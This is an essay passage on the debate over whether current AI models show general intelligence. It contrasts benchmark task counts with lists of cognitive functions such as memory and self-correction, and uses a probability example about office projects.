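The results on ARC-AGI-3 are a better reply, because GPT-6 Astra learned new games from fewer actions than people did. It needed an enormous amount of training data first, but human babies don't start from nothing either, since evolution has already shaped their brains. The comparison is limited, though, because evolution didn't give anyone a library of worked examples in law and programming.

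The theory of special cases also does not easily explain new mathematics. No training text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model may have found its contribution by recombining known methods, but mathematicians often do that too. Memory of past examples probably explains more about routine work, where most requests resemble something already written.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the much stronger position that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Even if mathematics can't model a human mind, a machine might still do the same tasks in another way. Chess programs became better than every human player without anyone modelling a grandmaster's mind.

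### Counting tasks and counting functions

Much of this dispute continues because Chen and colleagues count tasks, such as proving a theorem or answering a medical question, while their critics tend to count functions, such as lasting memory, self-correction and pursuing goals of one's own. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them.

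A system with only a few functions can do a very large number of tasks. Suppose that 90% of the tasks in an office need only reading, writing and reasoning, and the other 10% also need a memory of what happened last month. A model without that memory can do nine tasks out of ten. But if a project consists of 20 tasks chosen at random, the chance that none of them needs the missing memory is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

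The model could then finish only about one project in eight without help. Something like this may explain why models with very high benchmark scores still fall short of Epoch's standard for employees, although good notes would close part of the gap.

A rat is the opposite case. It has most of the functions in an inventory of the brain, apart from language, but can do none of the office's tasks. It therefore looks more general than Claude if we count functions instead of tasks.

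The definition in the Nature comment doesn't settle which tasks to count. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, notes that it begins with almost everything a human can do cognitively, but Chen and colleagues then call it biased to require control of a body. If controlling a hand is a cognitive task, their definition includes it, and language models fail on a large class of tasks. Otherwise, they need to explain why recognising a cup is cognitive but reaching for it isn't. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, criticises a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". An intelligence might be general without having the same range as a person's.

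Longer and less predictable tests would bring the two counts closer together. A three-month job in which the work keeps changing would still be a task, but a system could hardly do it well without remembering, learning and noticing its own mistakes. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which would be a step in this direction.
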